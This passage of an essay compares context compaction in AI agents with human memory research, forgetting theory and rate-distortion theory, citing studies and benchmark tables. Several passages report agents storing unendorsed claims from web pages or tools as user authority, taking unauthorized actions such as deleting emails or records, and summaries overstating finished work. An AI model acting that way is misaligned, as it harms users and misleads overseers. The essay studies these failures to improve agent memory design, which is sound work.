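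The agent's version is a claim from a web page, document or tool that ends up in memory as though the user had made it. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of histories that contained the same claim, such as that the user lives in Seattle. In one history the user made the claim, and in the other it came from a source the user had not endorsed. The study combined seven models with seven sets of instructions for writing memories. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some unendorsed claims were stored with too much authority, and the remaining combination avoided this only because it stored none of them. The claim did not have to be false or malicious for this to happen, though an attacker could exploit the error.

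When Zhan and colleagues gave agents memories without their sources, the agents took an unauthorized action in 50.3% of cases on average. These were memories that agents keep for later tasks, which differ somewhat from compaction summaries written partway through a task. But in both, a model turns a history with many sources into a shorter text with one voice.

One result from Zhan and colleagues bears directly on Schacter's defence. When they made the models keep the claim in question, 55.8% of the unendorsed claims gained authority they should not have had. When the prompt also told the models to keep track of who had said what and whether the user had agreed, that share fell to 9.9%, and the models retained almost as many claims as before. Most of these errors were therefore a defect that a better prompt could fix, rather than a necessary result of remembering the claim.

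The best-known form of bias is consistency bias, in which people remember their past as more like their present than it was. Schacter cites a study in which people rated their attitudes to issues such as legalizing marijuana in 1973 and again in 1982. When they recalled their 1973 answers, their recollections were closer to their 1982 views than to what they had said in 1973. Bias can also make people exaggerate how much they have changed. Students who had taken a study-skills course remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, presumably because they expected to have improved.

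Schacter's update adds a study from the week before Ireland's 2018 referendum on abortion. Researchers showed more than 3,000 people a mixture of real and invented news stories, and 48% claimed to remember an invented one. People were more likely to "remember" a made-up scandal about the side they opposed. These errors come from relying on general knowledge, which also helps people anticipate events.

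Summarizers sometimes rewrite a request to fit the work in progress. In 15 of the 29 failures that Min and Chen traced to a summary entry, the entry restated the task with a different meaning. One user wanted to send a friend the movie titles the friend had asked for. The summary reduced this to sending the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found. In the email experiment by Wang and colleagues, one summary turned a request to suggest deletions into a task to delete promotional messages and spam. Summaries that overstate how much work the agent has finished may be related.

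These cases resemble consistency bias, but careless simplification would explain them equally well. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have a summarizer summarize the same history twice, with a different current plan each time, and check whether its account of the past shifts towards each plan. Nobody appears to have run this test on compaction summaries.

### Persistence

In an experiment that Schacter described in 1999, women who had been sexually abused saw trauma-related words and were told to remember some and forget others. Women without post-traumatic stress disorder remembered fewer of the words they were told to forget than of the words they were told to remember, but women with the disorder showed no such difference. Schacter (2021), in *On the evolution of a functional approach to memory*, argues that such persistence is a drawback of remembering dangerous events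 well, and that persistence, like transience, is an adaptation in the strict evolutionary sense.

Agents sometimes act on old or mistaken information. In one case from Lee and colleagues, according to a stored lesson, a household task involving a lamp was complete once an object sat beside the lit lamp. The run that produced the lesson contradicted it, but an agent followed the lesson and failed a task it could solve without any memory. The researchers examined 355 failures with memory on tasks that agents had solved three times out of three without it, and attributed 20% to a wrong item in memory. *STALE* (2026) tests models on 400 situations where new information conflicts with old. It reports that models can recognize a memory as outdated and still not apply the update, and that questions that assume the outdated information is true easily mislead them.

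Within a single task, however, errors may be less persistent than they look. Min and Chen found that only 20.5% of unsupported decisions and plans reappeared in the next summary, and 5.3% were still there three summaries later. Each summary still contained about four unsupported entries because the summarizer kept producing new ones, so deleting a bad entry once doesn't solve the problem.

Stale items in an agent's summary differ from persistent memories in humans because the agent relies on information that is wrong, while a person with a traumatic memory wants to be rid of one that is often broadly accurate. Agents might benefit from more persistence in Schacter's sense. A summarizer that gave special weight to anything dangerous or irreversible would probably have kept the museum curator's instruction to ask before deleting.

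### What the seven sins leave out

People forget quickly at first and then more slowly, and a good reminder can often bring back something that seemed lost. Compaction discards material all at once, and, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, that material no longer reaches the model in later steps. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) found that summaries were about half as long as a history of 2,000 tokens, but only 3% as long as one of 96,000. Asking for more detail made little difference on long histories.

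*CompAct-Bench* (2026) tested compaction on tasks that an agent had reliably completed without it. After the context was cut to a tenth of its size, the agent completed between 46.0% and 68.5% of the tasks, depending on which model wrote the summary. The loss may be smaller when an agent's work is saved outside the context. In experiments by Salle and colleagues, where much of the agents' progress stayed on disk, two models with large context windows did about equally well whether compaction started at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens.

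Chance also affects which facts an agent keeps. Cim and colleagues had four open models summarize the same long history ten times each, and the summaries differed considerably in length and content. An agent may therefore keep a fact in one run and lose it in the next for reasons unrelated to the fact.

Schacter's categories also assume that the same person has the experience, stores it and recalls it, whereas the summarizer and the agent can be different models. Even when they are the same model, the software may present them as different. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the prompts used by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The prompts request a handoff summary for "another LLM that will resume the task", and then describe it to the agent as the work of another language model. The agent is then more like someone taking over a colleague's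 work from notes than someone remembering. The choice of summarizer can matter. In the experiments by Salle and colleagues, methods that discarded more, such as having a smaller model write the summaries, lowered some agents' scores by up to 20 points and did not lower others'.

*TRUSTMEM* (2026) uses simpler categories made for agents, sorting errors in memory updates into omission, corruption and hallucination (adding a new, unsupported fact). These are easier to apply than the seven sins because a judge can compare the memory with the text it came from. But they don't cover why an error occurred, which Schacter's defence depends on.

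The last difference is that an agent's original log may survive. An agent with access to its log can check a memory against it, whereas people cannot replay an experience. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, agents averaged 79.5 points without memory, 87.0 with stored lessons and 90.2 when they could also look up the runs behind the lessons. Lookup also reduced the failure rate from 6.5% to 4.5% on tasks that agents normally solved without memory.

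Lee and colleagues told their agents to look when a lesson lacked detail, conflicted with another or came from a failed run, or when an action failed. These triggers work when the agent can see a doubtful lesson, but if an instruction has been lost from a summary, none of them fires until something goes wrong. Deleting a record of a real vase would not even produce an error message.

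## When forgetting improves prediction and performance

Looking something up takes an agent time and tokens, so it is worth doing only if the answer is likely to matter. Searching memory takes people effort too, and in 1989 Anderson and Milson, the psychologists whom Schacter quoted, proposed an explanation of forgetting based on that effort. A later explanation, which draws on machine learning, holds that forgetting details would improve people's predictions even if remembering them took no effort. If either explanation applies to agents, a compacted agent should sometimes be more efficient or more accurate than one that keeps its whole history.

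### The cost of searching memory

Anderson's approach, called rational analysis, works out what an ideal memory would do in a given environment and then checks whether people's memories behave that way. Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, give the rule for an ideal search. Let *p* be the probability that someone needs a particular memory now, *G* the gain from retrieving it and *C* the cost of considering it. An ideal memory considers the likeliest candidates first and stops when

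*C* > *pG*

because from then on the expected gain no longer covers the cost. Anderson and Schooler call *p* the need probability. The rule uses the same *G* for every memory, which is a poor fit for an instruction that an agent rarely needs but must not lose.

This claim is about the resources needed to search memory, not to store it, so it is compatible with the evidence that people store much more detail about pictures than they can readily recall.

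The rule is useful only if memory can estimate *p*. On Anderson and Milson's account, it does so from how often and how recently a person has used a particular memory, and from how closely the present situation resembles the earlier ones. To work out what the estimates should look like, they borrowed statistical models of library loans and computer file access. Schooler and Anderson (1991), in *Does Memory Reflect Statistical Regularity in the Environment?*, list several problems with these models. Libraries may not make the same demands as daily life. The published library and file data also supported only the assumption that some items get more use than others, not that an item's popularity rises and falls over time.

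### Headlines, parents and email

Anderson and Schooler counted real demands on memory in two years of *New York Times* headlines, recordings of people talking to young children, and the email Anderson had received since 1985. Each word in a headline required a reader to recall what it referred to, and each email required Anderson to recall something about its sender.

For the children's speech, a program counted how often each word occurred in the first 100 utterances and checked whether it occurred in the 101st. It then moved forward one utterance and repeated the process, through a collection of more than 18,500 utterances.

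An item's past frequency was an excellent predictor of whether it would appear next. A word that had appeared in headlines on 20 of the past 100 days had roughly a 20% chance of appearing the next day. For speech, the chance was about 0.76 times the past rate, and for email it was about 0.9 times.

The effect of time since the last appearance followed a power law. For headlines, the best fit was

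ln(odds) = −1.95 − 0.73 ln(*t*)

where *t* is the number of days since the word last appeared and the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). The exponent was 0.73 for headlines, 0.77 for speech and 0.83 for email.

If a politician's name was in the headlines yesterday, the formula gives a 12.5% chance that it will be there today. The chance is 2.6% if the last mention was 10 days ago, and 0.5% if it was 100 days ago. If recalling who the politician is were worth 50 times the effort of considering the memory, the search would be worthwhile as long as *p* is above 1/50, which is for about 14 days. If recalling it were worth 200 times the effort, the search would be worthwhile for about 98 days.

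Under a power law, each doubling of the delay cuts the odds by the same proportion, here about 40%, so old items keep a small chance of being useful. Exponential forgetting, which many people expect, would instead cut the odds by the same proportion every day. If the odds for the politician's name fell by 40% a day, the chance after 10 days would be 0.15%.

Human forgetting also roughly follows a power law. In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus measured how much effort he saved when relearning lists of nonsense syllables after delays of 20 minutes to 31 days, and a curve of this form fits his results closely. Its exponent is only 0.126, but Anderson and Schooler predicted that the form of the curve would match, not its steepness.

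They also found that items that had appeared twice in quick succession were likely to reappear soon, but their chances of reappearing fell quickly after that. The chances fell more slowly for items whose two appearances were far apart. People's memories show a similar pattern, in that widely spaced study helps on later tests. The pattern makes sense if a burst of mentions usually means a passing story.

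Anderson and Schooler believe that memory has this form because the environment does, though they acknowledge that someone could still call the match a coincidence. Email cannot have shaped human memory, so their explanation requires the same statistics to appear in many settings. *The environmental basis of memory* (2023) provides some further support. It finds very similar statistics for words in tweets from popular sources and in comments on popular Reddit forums. Both collections are large enough to study detailed patterns of past use.

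Even if the explanation is right, it justifies only making a memory harder to retrieve until *p* rises again. Compaction goes further and deletes the memory from the context.

### Forgetting as protection against overfitting

Richards and Frankland (2017), in *The Persistence and Transience of Memory*, argue that forgetting would be useful even in a brain with plenty of space, because it removes outdated information and helps people generalize. They doubt that people forget to make room, since they estimate that a tenth of the brain's 80 to 90 billion neurons could reliably store about a billion memories.

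Animal experiments support the point about outdated information. Researchers taught flies that one of two odors came with a shock, then paired the shock with the other odor instead. Blocking a protein called Rac slowed forgetting, and these flies were worse at learning the new pairing. Flies with extra Rac activity forgot faster and learned it better. In another experiment, mice learned where a platform was hidden in a pool of water. Increasing the growth of new neurons in the hippocampus made them forget the location, and they were then quicker to find the platform when the researchers moved it.

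In a further experiment, mice with extra neuron growth were better at learning new pairings of places and odors when these conflicted with pairings they already knew, but had no advantage with unfamiliar places and odors. Faster learning is therefore unlikely to explain the earlier result.

The argument about generalization relies on a problem in statistics called overfitting, in which a model matches its data so closely that it learns the accidents along with the pattern. Suppose that a courier's trips take two minutes per kilometer on average, give or take a minute at traffic lights. Trips of 1, 2, 3 and 4 kilometers take 3, 3, 7 and 7 minutes. The best straight line through these figures is

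minutes = 1 + 1.6 × kilometers

A straight line fitted to the four trips doesn't match any of them exactly, and it is off by 1.2 minutes on two. For a 5-kilometer trip it predicts 9 minutes, close to the true average of 10. A cubic curve can pass through all four points exactly, but it predicts minus 5 minutes for the same trip.

Machine-learning researchers limit overfitting through regularization, which means any method that pushes a model towards simplicity. In weight decay, for example, training minimizes

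error on the data + λ(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + …)

where each *w* is one of the network's weights and λ sets how much simplicity counts. A weight then stays large only if it does enough to reduce the error. *The importance of forgetting* mentions two related methods, one that sets some weights to zero after training and one that randomly drops neurons during it. Richards and Frankland suggest that forgetting does a similar job in the brain. Someone who remembers that soccer balls are made of pentagons and hexagons will recognize a new ball more easily than someone who has stored the exact markings of every ball they have seen.

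This goes further than Schacter needs to. If losing the detail is itself useful, a version of the useful-error claim is true.

### Networks that memorize and still generalize

Research on very large networks has complicated the comparison with machine learning. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes an experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues in which image-classifying networks could memorize a large set of images with random labels, even with regularization. The same kinds of network generalized well when they learned from correct labels, although by the reasoning behind the courier example, models with that much capacity should do badly on new images.

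Part of the explanation seems to be that networks tend to learn simple patterns first, because training reinforces a pattern shared by many examples more often than any single exception. Networks can also show benign overfitting, in which they memorize odd examples but use the general pattern everywhere else, so the memorization harms predictions only for inputs close to those examples.

Memorizing can even help, because a network that stores an atypical bird such as a penguin as an exception doesn't have to distort its general representation of birds to fit it. The essay adds that learning for one task discards information that a sufficiently different task may need later, so keeping a record of specific experiences can make new kinds of generalization possible.

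These results show that a system can generalize without forgetting, which fits the finding by Warner and colleagues that people with better memory for detail tended to generalize better. They don't refute Richards and Frankland, since brains may differ from these networks and forgetting may still be one good way to avoid overfitting.

Compaction resembles regularization less than human forgetting does, because it changes only the text that a trained model reads, while weight decay changes what a network learns during training. Compaction can help if the model would otherwise rely too much on irrelevant or outdated parts of its history, but such reliance is overfitting only by analogy.

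### Long histories and context rot

There is good evidence that irrelevant text makes language models perform worse. *Context Rot* (2025), from Chroma, a company that makes search software for AI applications, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. The researchers kept each task equally hard and changed only the length of the input. In one test, they asked a question whose answer was in a single sentence hidden in a text. Models that could answer when the text was short did worse as it grew, and their accuracy fell faster when the hidden sentence was less similar to the question.

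Accuracy fell when the text included a sentence that resembled the answer but did not answer the question. For example, one question asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, and an added sentence gave a professor's advice. Four such sentences lowered accuracy more than one did, and the effect was stronger in longer texts.

Another of Chroma's tests, closer to an agent's situation, had models answer 306 questions about earlier conversations between a user and an assistant. The models received either a history of about 113,000 tokens or just the relevant parts, which averaged about 300 tokens. Every model did considerably better with the relevant parts alone. Letting models reason before they answered improved scores in both conditions but did not close the gap. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not include the dates it needed,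 although they were there.

The result shows how much removing the irrelevant 99.7% of its context can help a model. It probably overstates what compaction can achieve, because the people who picked out the relevant parts knew the question, whereas a summarizer has to work without it.

Chroma does not explain why long inputs hurt performance. Counterintuitively, models found the hidden sentence more easily when the surrounding sentences were in random order than when they formed a coherent essay.

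### Masking against summarizing

If irrelevant text is the problem, deleting it may work as well as summarizing it. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, compared the two methods on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The deletion method, called observation masking, replaced every tool output more than ten turns old with a short placeholder but kept all of the agent's reasoning and actions. In the summarization method, a model summarized the oldest 21 turns whenever 31 had built up. Both methods left the original task in place.

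Tool outputs are an obvious target, since they made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn. The results give the share of problems solved and the average cost of each attempt:

| Model | Full history | Masking | Summarizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, with thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
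| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

Masking cut the cost of running Qwen3-Coder on all 500 problems from about $645 to $305. None of the gains in accuracy was statistically significant. The only significant changes were losses for Gemini with thinking, where summarizing lowered accuracy by nine percentage points. For these agents, forgetting was mainly a way to do similar work for less money, which supports the budget claim better than the idea that losing detail is good in itself.

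Summarizing usually cost a little more than masking. Writing the summaries accounted for up to 7% of the cost, and agents often took longer with summaries; Qwen3-Coder took 13% more turns than with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that a summary can hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead an agent to stop. If they are right, the agent is forgetting something it needed to know, that its approach was not working. However, Qwen3-32B without thinking took more turns with masking than with its full history.

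Masking by age amounts to a crude estimate of need probability. It accounts for recency but not for how often the agent has used something, and it may keep the old contents of a file that the agent has since changed. The right cutoff also varies between programs. A window of ten turns worked well in SWE-agent, which the main experiments used, but performance fell sharply in another program, OpenHands, until the researchers lengthened the window to 58 turns. They think ten turns of OpenHands history contain less useful information because OpenHands keeps failed attempts that SWE-agent removes.

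Another limit of masking is that the history keeps growing, so Lindenbauer and colleagues tried masking first and summarizing only after many more turns. On 50 problems, the combination cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summarizing alone. Its solve rate was 2.6 percentage points higher than that of the agent with its full history, though this amounts to little more than one extra problem solved.

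### Longer tasks and newer models

Agents now attempt longer tasks than software fixes. Salle and colleagues tested newer models on three harder benchmarks, in which agents had to reproduce machine-learning papers (PaperBench), rebuild existing programs (ProgramBench) or train small language models within ten hours (PostTrainBench). When compaction started at 160,000 tokens instead of 380,000, GPT-5.4 averaged 15 compactions per run instead of two, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about five instead of fewer than one.

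Yet these models scored about the same across the range of thresholds. If shorter histories helped, scores should have been highest at the lowest threshold. Either context rot is mild for these models at such lengths, or the benefit of a shorter context roughly cancels out what compaction loses. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, did worse with frequent compaction on PaperBench, scoring 0.38 out of 1 at a threshold of 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 and above. Its ProgramBench scores varied little with the threshold. The PostTrainBench results were too variable to show whether the threshold mattered for any model. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, compacted too rarely to be informative.

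Salle and colleagues found that the older model's results declined after about eight compactions, while GPT-5.4 held up even after 16 or more, so the number of compactions alone did not explain the older model's difficulties. Newer models may write better summaries, or they may have had more practice during training at continuing from one.

The researchers also compared five ways of compacting at the 160,000-token threshold. These are the PaperBench scores:

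| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own model writes a summary | About 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Same, but clear old tool outputs as well | Similar | Similar | Similar |
| Same, but save the full history to disk | Similar | Similar | 0.24 |
| Same, but delete older reasoning first | Similar | 0.43 | Similar |
| A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes the summary | Similar | 0.43 | 0.18 |

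No method clearly beat the ordinary summary on any benchmark, and on ProgramBench the choice made no significant difference. Summaries by the small model, Haiku, worked for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for the two OpenAI models, perhaps because Anthropic makes both Haiku and Opus. These comparisons cover only a few tasks, with two runs of each per setting, and leave out runs that produced nothing the researchers could grade, so they are better evidence against large differences than against small ones.

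Salle and colleagues argue that such benchmarks are lenient tests of compaction, because an agent can reread its own files to recover most of what it forgets, except its rules. The goals are also fixed, so few instructions go out of date. These tests were therefore unlikely to detect the kind of benefit that the mice got from forgetting.

*Recursive Language Models*, a paper by Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab, reports results for an agent that used GPT-5 with compaction. The agent scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of finding answers in a large collection of documents, but 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line of the input. The two tests differ in other ways, so compaction may not account for the whole gap. Still, a summary can safely leave out most of a text only when the task doesn't depend on the omitted parts.

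### Abstraction or less clutter

A shorter history could help because the summary states a useful general rule, or simply because there is less text to distract the agent. The evidence so far favors the second explanation. Lindenbauer and colleagues found that masking, which produces no new general statements, did about as well as summarizing in four of five setups and better in the fifth. The 300-token excerpts in Chroma's experiment also brought a large improvement without any abstraction. Salle and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that clearing old tool results improved its agents' performance by 29% in an internal search test.

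Abstraction may still help, because masking keeps the agent's reasoning. In the museum example, masking would eventually remove the list of 140 prints called "Untitled" but keep the agent's remark that titles cannot identify duplicates. The agent would have drawn that general lesson itself before the list was deleted. That may be why GPT-5.4 did so much worse when the software removed its older reasoning before summarizing, although the other two models in the table did not.

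None of these studies compared a summary with word-for-word excerpts of the same length from the same history, which could separate the explanations. If the summary did better, the advantage would have to come from how it restated the material.

A summary that does contain a good rule may also need to keep the exceptions, as the penguin and the museum's two vases show.

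## Rate-distortion theory and the choice of what a summary may lose

Whether a summary can reasonably leave out an exception depends on how much room it has and how much the resulting mistake would matter. Rate-distortion theory, which dates from the 1950s, relates the two mathematically. Engineers use it to design compressed formats for sound and video, and psychologists have applied it to human memory. It also makes the budget claim precise, because an error is the best available result only if no other use of the same capacity would do better.

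### Rate and loss

The rate is the average amount of information, in bits, that a compressed record keeps about each item. The loss function scores how bad it is to reconstruct one thing when the original was another. If *X* is the original and *Y* the reconstruction, the lowest rate that keeps the expected loss down to *L* is

*R*(*L*) = min *I*(*X*; *Y*), subject to E[*ℓ*(*X*, *Y*)] ≤ *L*

Here *ℓ* is the loss function, E is the average over everything that might need storing, and the minimum is over every possible rule for turning originals into reconstructions. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*) measures how much the reconstruction reveals about the original:

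*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))]

Plotting *R* against *L* gives the rate-distortion curve. Bates and Jacobs (2020), in *Efficient Data Compression in Perception and Perceptual Memory*, use the same relationship in the other direction, fixing the capacity and looking for the smallest loss. This is closer to the situation of a person or an agent with limited capacity.

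Suppose an agent has checked whether each of several thousand museum records has a photograph. Half of them do, in no particular pattern, and all errors are equally bad. Storing all the answers takes one bit per record. If the agent has room for only a third of a bit per record, it could keep every third answer and guess the rest, which would make about a third of its answers wrong.

It would do better to take the answers in threes and keep only the majority. "Yes, no, yes" becomes "yes", which the agent later reads back as "yes, yes, yes". All three answers agree a quarter of the time, and otherwise exactly one is wrong, so the error rate falls to 25%. More elaborate codes, which compress long runs of answers together, can get closer to a limit that no code can beat. For this case the formula for the limit is

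*R*(*L*) = 1 + *L* log₂ *L* + (1 − *L*) log₂(1 − *L*)

where *L* is the error rate, up to one half.

| Bits kept per answer | Lowest possible error rate | Error rate from keeping some answers and guessing the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 3/4 | 4% | 13% |
| 1/2 | 11% | 25% |
| 1/3 | 17% | 33% |
| 1/4 | 21% | 38% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

Light compression adds little error. Removing the first quarter of a bit adds about 4 percentage points, compared with about 29 for the last quarter.

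An agent that knows what is typical can store even less. If 90% of the records had photographs, an agent that knew this could store nothing, answer "yes" every time and be wrong only 10% of the time. But all its errors would be about the records without photographs. The majority code has the same tendency, since it always loses the record that differs from the majority.

### How compression produces gist-like errors

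People's memory errors follow a similar pattern. Many people remember the Monopoly man wearing a monocle, which he has never had, presumably because it suits a rich old gentleman. *Adaptive compression as a unifying framework for episodic and semantic memory* (Nagy, Orbán and Wu, 2025) describes how efficient compression would produce such errors. People store an experience mainly as an interpretation in terms of their general knowledge, which serves as a model of the world, and later use that model to fill in the missing details.

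Bates and Jacobs consider objects that vary along one dimension and fall into two categories, with typical values of 0 and 100. With plenty of capacity, the best reconstruction stays close to each object's true value, but with very little, it is the typical value for the object's category, so an object at 30 is reconstructed as something close to 0.

Nagy, Török and Orbán (2020) propose in *Optimal forgetting* that as a memory ages, the brain gives it less capacity, which moves it along the rate-distortion curve. At first, a person can recall the event word for word. Later, general knowledge supplies more and more of the detail, and eventually even the gist of the event is lost. This fits evidence that gist-based errors increase with delay, as a memory becomes less likely to be needed.

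Researchers have tested the idea with neural networks that compress an input into a short code and then reconstruct it. Networks trained on ordinary language reproduce the DRM word-list illusion because they rebuild the list from a code for its general meaning. The theory also explains why chess experts remember positions better than novices, but only when the positions are of a familiar kind. *A compressed code for memory discrimination* links heavier compression of pictures to more false alarms, in which people mistake a similar picture for one they studied.

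A rival explanation is that memory is noisy and people correct for the noise by leaning towards what is typical. Bates and Jacobs acknowledge that the two accounts often make the same predictions. The predictions differ when the range of things to remember gets wider. A memory with limited capacity has to spread that capacity more thinly, so performance should fall steadily, whereas a merely noisy memory should hold up better. In an experiment by Bates and colleagues with drawings of plants, the results were closer to what the limited-capacity account predicts.

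The same drawings provided evidence that memory depends on the loss function. Participants learned to sort the plants by, for example, leaf width, while leaf angle made no difference. Afterwards they remembered width more accurately and angle less accurately. In an older experiment, people judged the loudness of tones and lost more points for overestimating than for underestimating. They overestimated less often and underestimated more often than people who faced equal penalties.

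These results suggest that people use their capacity sensibly, but they don't show that human memory reaches the rate-distortion curve. A wasteful system that relied on general knowledge would make the same kinds of errors, but more of them than its capacity required.

### Surprises and the coffee pot

In the photograph example, the agent knew that 90% of records had photographs, and that figure never changed. Nagy and colleagues argue that assuming a known, fixed world is the theory's main weakness as an account of human memory. People tend to remember surprising events in more detail than ordinary ones, but the theory implies that they should discard surprising events first when memory is limited. If a person's model of the world is correct, anything surprising must be a coincidence that is unlikely to recur.

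Their explanation is that people are still learning what the world is like, so they have to compress their experiences with a model that may be wrong. A wrong model can lead them to throw away the evidence they would need to correct it.

They illustrate this with someone learning to make coffee in a stovetop pot. Through trial and error, the person learns how the beans, the quantity and the grind affect the taste. The person ignores the weather, the music and the temperature of the water, and soon forgets them. Eventually the person finds a recipe that works every time, until one day the coffee tastes terrible because the water went in too cold and the grounds burned while it heated. A full record of the earlier pots would have shown the difference, but the person never thought the water's temperature was worth remembering.

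One solution would be to consider every possible explanation from the start and remember whatever might be relevant to each, but this quickly becomes impractical. Four variables have 543 possible causal structures, meaning patterns of which variables affect which others, and five have about 29,000. Remembering what is relevant to all of them would be as demanding as remembering every pot of coffee in full.

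Nagy and colleagues propose that people instead keep one working theory in semantic memory and store surprising episodes nearly raw in episodic memory, in case the theory is wrong. A detailed memory of the terrible coffee might include filling the pot from the cold tap. If a later pot made with preheated water tasted much better, the person could compare the two and work out what had happened.

They cite simulations in which artificial learners sorted stick-figure animals into species without knowing how many species there were. A learner that kept only its current theory tended to settle on too few species. Storing a few past examples helped considerably, and storing the most surprising ones helped more. An example was surprising if it changed what the learner believed, so random noise didn't count, however unpredictable.

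An experiment with people suggests the same. Participants had to work out how the stripes and spots on a "magic egg" changed the length of a stick. Fewer found the full rule if they saw eggs with both features first. Many in this group worked out what the stripes did once they moved on to simpler eggs, but they couldn't apply this to the eggs they had already seen. They may not have stored the earlier examples in a usable form, since they had no theory to organize them.

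In the full proposal, memory compresses events to varying degrees, reducing routine ones to a gist and keeping surprising ones in detail. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether such a memory would keep enough information to correct a wrong theory.

A compacted agent could fall into the same trap as the coffee maker. If it believes that a bug is in one file, a summary organized around that belief may drop an unexpected error message that points to another file. In the museum run, "these are duplicates" is an efficient summary because it is nearly always true, but it loses the two different vases.

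Some indirect evidence suggests that machine compression loses surprises. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026), a survey of compression methods for language models, cites a study of methods that turn a text into a few strings of numbers instead of a written summary. These methods lost very little on ordinary questions about documents but failed systematically on some tests of exact recall, and one failure was losing surprising items.

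### Keeping what would change a decision

Another way to choose what to keep is to ask whether a detail would change what the agent does. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) builds a loss function on this idea. Suppose an agent's memory can be in only a limited number of states, and the agent cannot tell apart any histories that lead to the same state. Let *μ*(*h*, *a*) be the expected reward, between 0 and 1, for taking action *a* after history *h* in response to a particular request. The decision loss is

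Δ(*h*, *a*) = max *μ*(*h*, ·) − *μ*(*h*, *a*)

which is how much worse the action is than the best one available to an agent that remembered everything.

The paper then proves an exact boundary for safe forgetting. A group of histories can share a memory state, with a loss of no more than *ε* in any of them, if and only if some single action *a* has Δ(*h*, *a*) ≤ *ε* for every history *h* in the group. The proof is short, because an agent that can't tell the histories apart has to act the same way in all of them. It makes no difference how similar the histories are. For two histories, the smallest loss at which they can share a state is

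*d*(*h*, *h*′) = min over *a* of max{Δ(*h*, *a*), Δ(*h*′, *a*)}

For an invented example, suppose the museum agent has a list of suspected duplicates and must either ask the curator about them or delete them. There are three possible histories:

- In history A, the curator said to ask before deleting, and the agent found the duplicates by comparing accession numbers.
- History B is identical except that the curator never gave that instruction.
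- In history C, the curator gave the instruction, but the agent arrived at the same list after dozens of failed searches and a long read through scanned catalogue cards.

The rewards might be as follows. Asking is worth less in history B because it holds up the work for no reason.

| History | Reward for asking | Reward for deleting |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.0 |

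If A and B share a memory state, asking loses nothing in A and 0.4 in B, while deleting loses 1 in A and nothing in B. Asking is the better compromise, so *d*(A, B) = 0.4. If A and C share a state, asking loses nothing in either, so *d*(A, C) = 0. With a maximum acceptable loss of 0.1, A can merge with C but not with B, even though A has few words in common with C and differs from B by only a few words.

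The figure of 0.4 is optimistic because it assumes the agent knows it might be in either A or B and therefore asks. A summary of A that dropped the instruction would look just like a summary of B, so the agent would delete the records and the loss in A would be 1.

Finding the best way to group many histories is NP-complete even when all the rewards are known, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. There are about 580 million ways to sort 20 histories into three groups. Comparing histories two at a time isn't enough, because every pair in a group may share a good action even though no single action suits the whole group.

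In practice this may not matter much. In simulations with 20 histories and three memory states, a fast approximate method had a loss of 0.161, compared with 0.148 for the best possible grouping. With five or more states, the two losses were almost identical. A more serious problem is that a real agent doesn't know the rewards.

### Benchmark results

The same paper tests a system called DeMem, which has a fixed number of memory slots. It lets different histories share a slot until there is evidence that they need different answers, and then splits the slot. The main tests, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, consist of questions about long past conversations. These are the shares of questions answered correctly by DeMem, by its closest rival, Mnemis, and by a model that received the whole history:

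| Test and model | DeMem | Mnemis | Whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, GPT-4o-mini | 91.1% | 88.8% | 68.1% |
| LoCoMo, GPT-4.1-mini | 92.0% | 90.6% | 76.3% |
| LongMemEval, GPT-4o-mini | 85.3% | 83.5% | 52.7% |
| LongMemEval, GPT-4.1-mini | 89.6% | 87.2% | 62.9% |

DeMem leads Mnemis by at most 2.4 percentage points. The standard deviation across runs was around 4 or 5 points, with only five runs each, so the lead could easily be due to chance. Both systems did much better than the model given the whole history, but the models tested were small and older, and may have more trouble with long inputs than current ones do.

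DeMem also had reference answers, which an agent at work would lack, and it scored possible answers against them to decide whether to split a slot. Even so, it missed 37% of the real conflicts in a sample the researchers checked. When it did split a slot, it was right 85% of the time. For something like the curator's instruction, a missed conflict is more dangerous than an unnecessary split, because the agent then treats two situations alike when it shouldn't.

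The evidence is better for the idea behind DeMem, that similarity is a poor guide to which information can share a memory. For 1,000 pairs of LoCoMo questions, the researchers measured how similar the relevant parts of the conversations were and whether a model could answer both questions from one short memory. The correlation between the two was only 0.10. With the same amount of text, choosing passages by similarity recovered 66% of the evidence needed for the answers, while DeMem recovered 83%.

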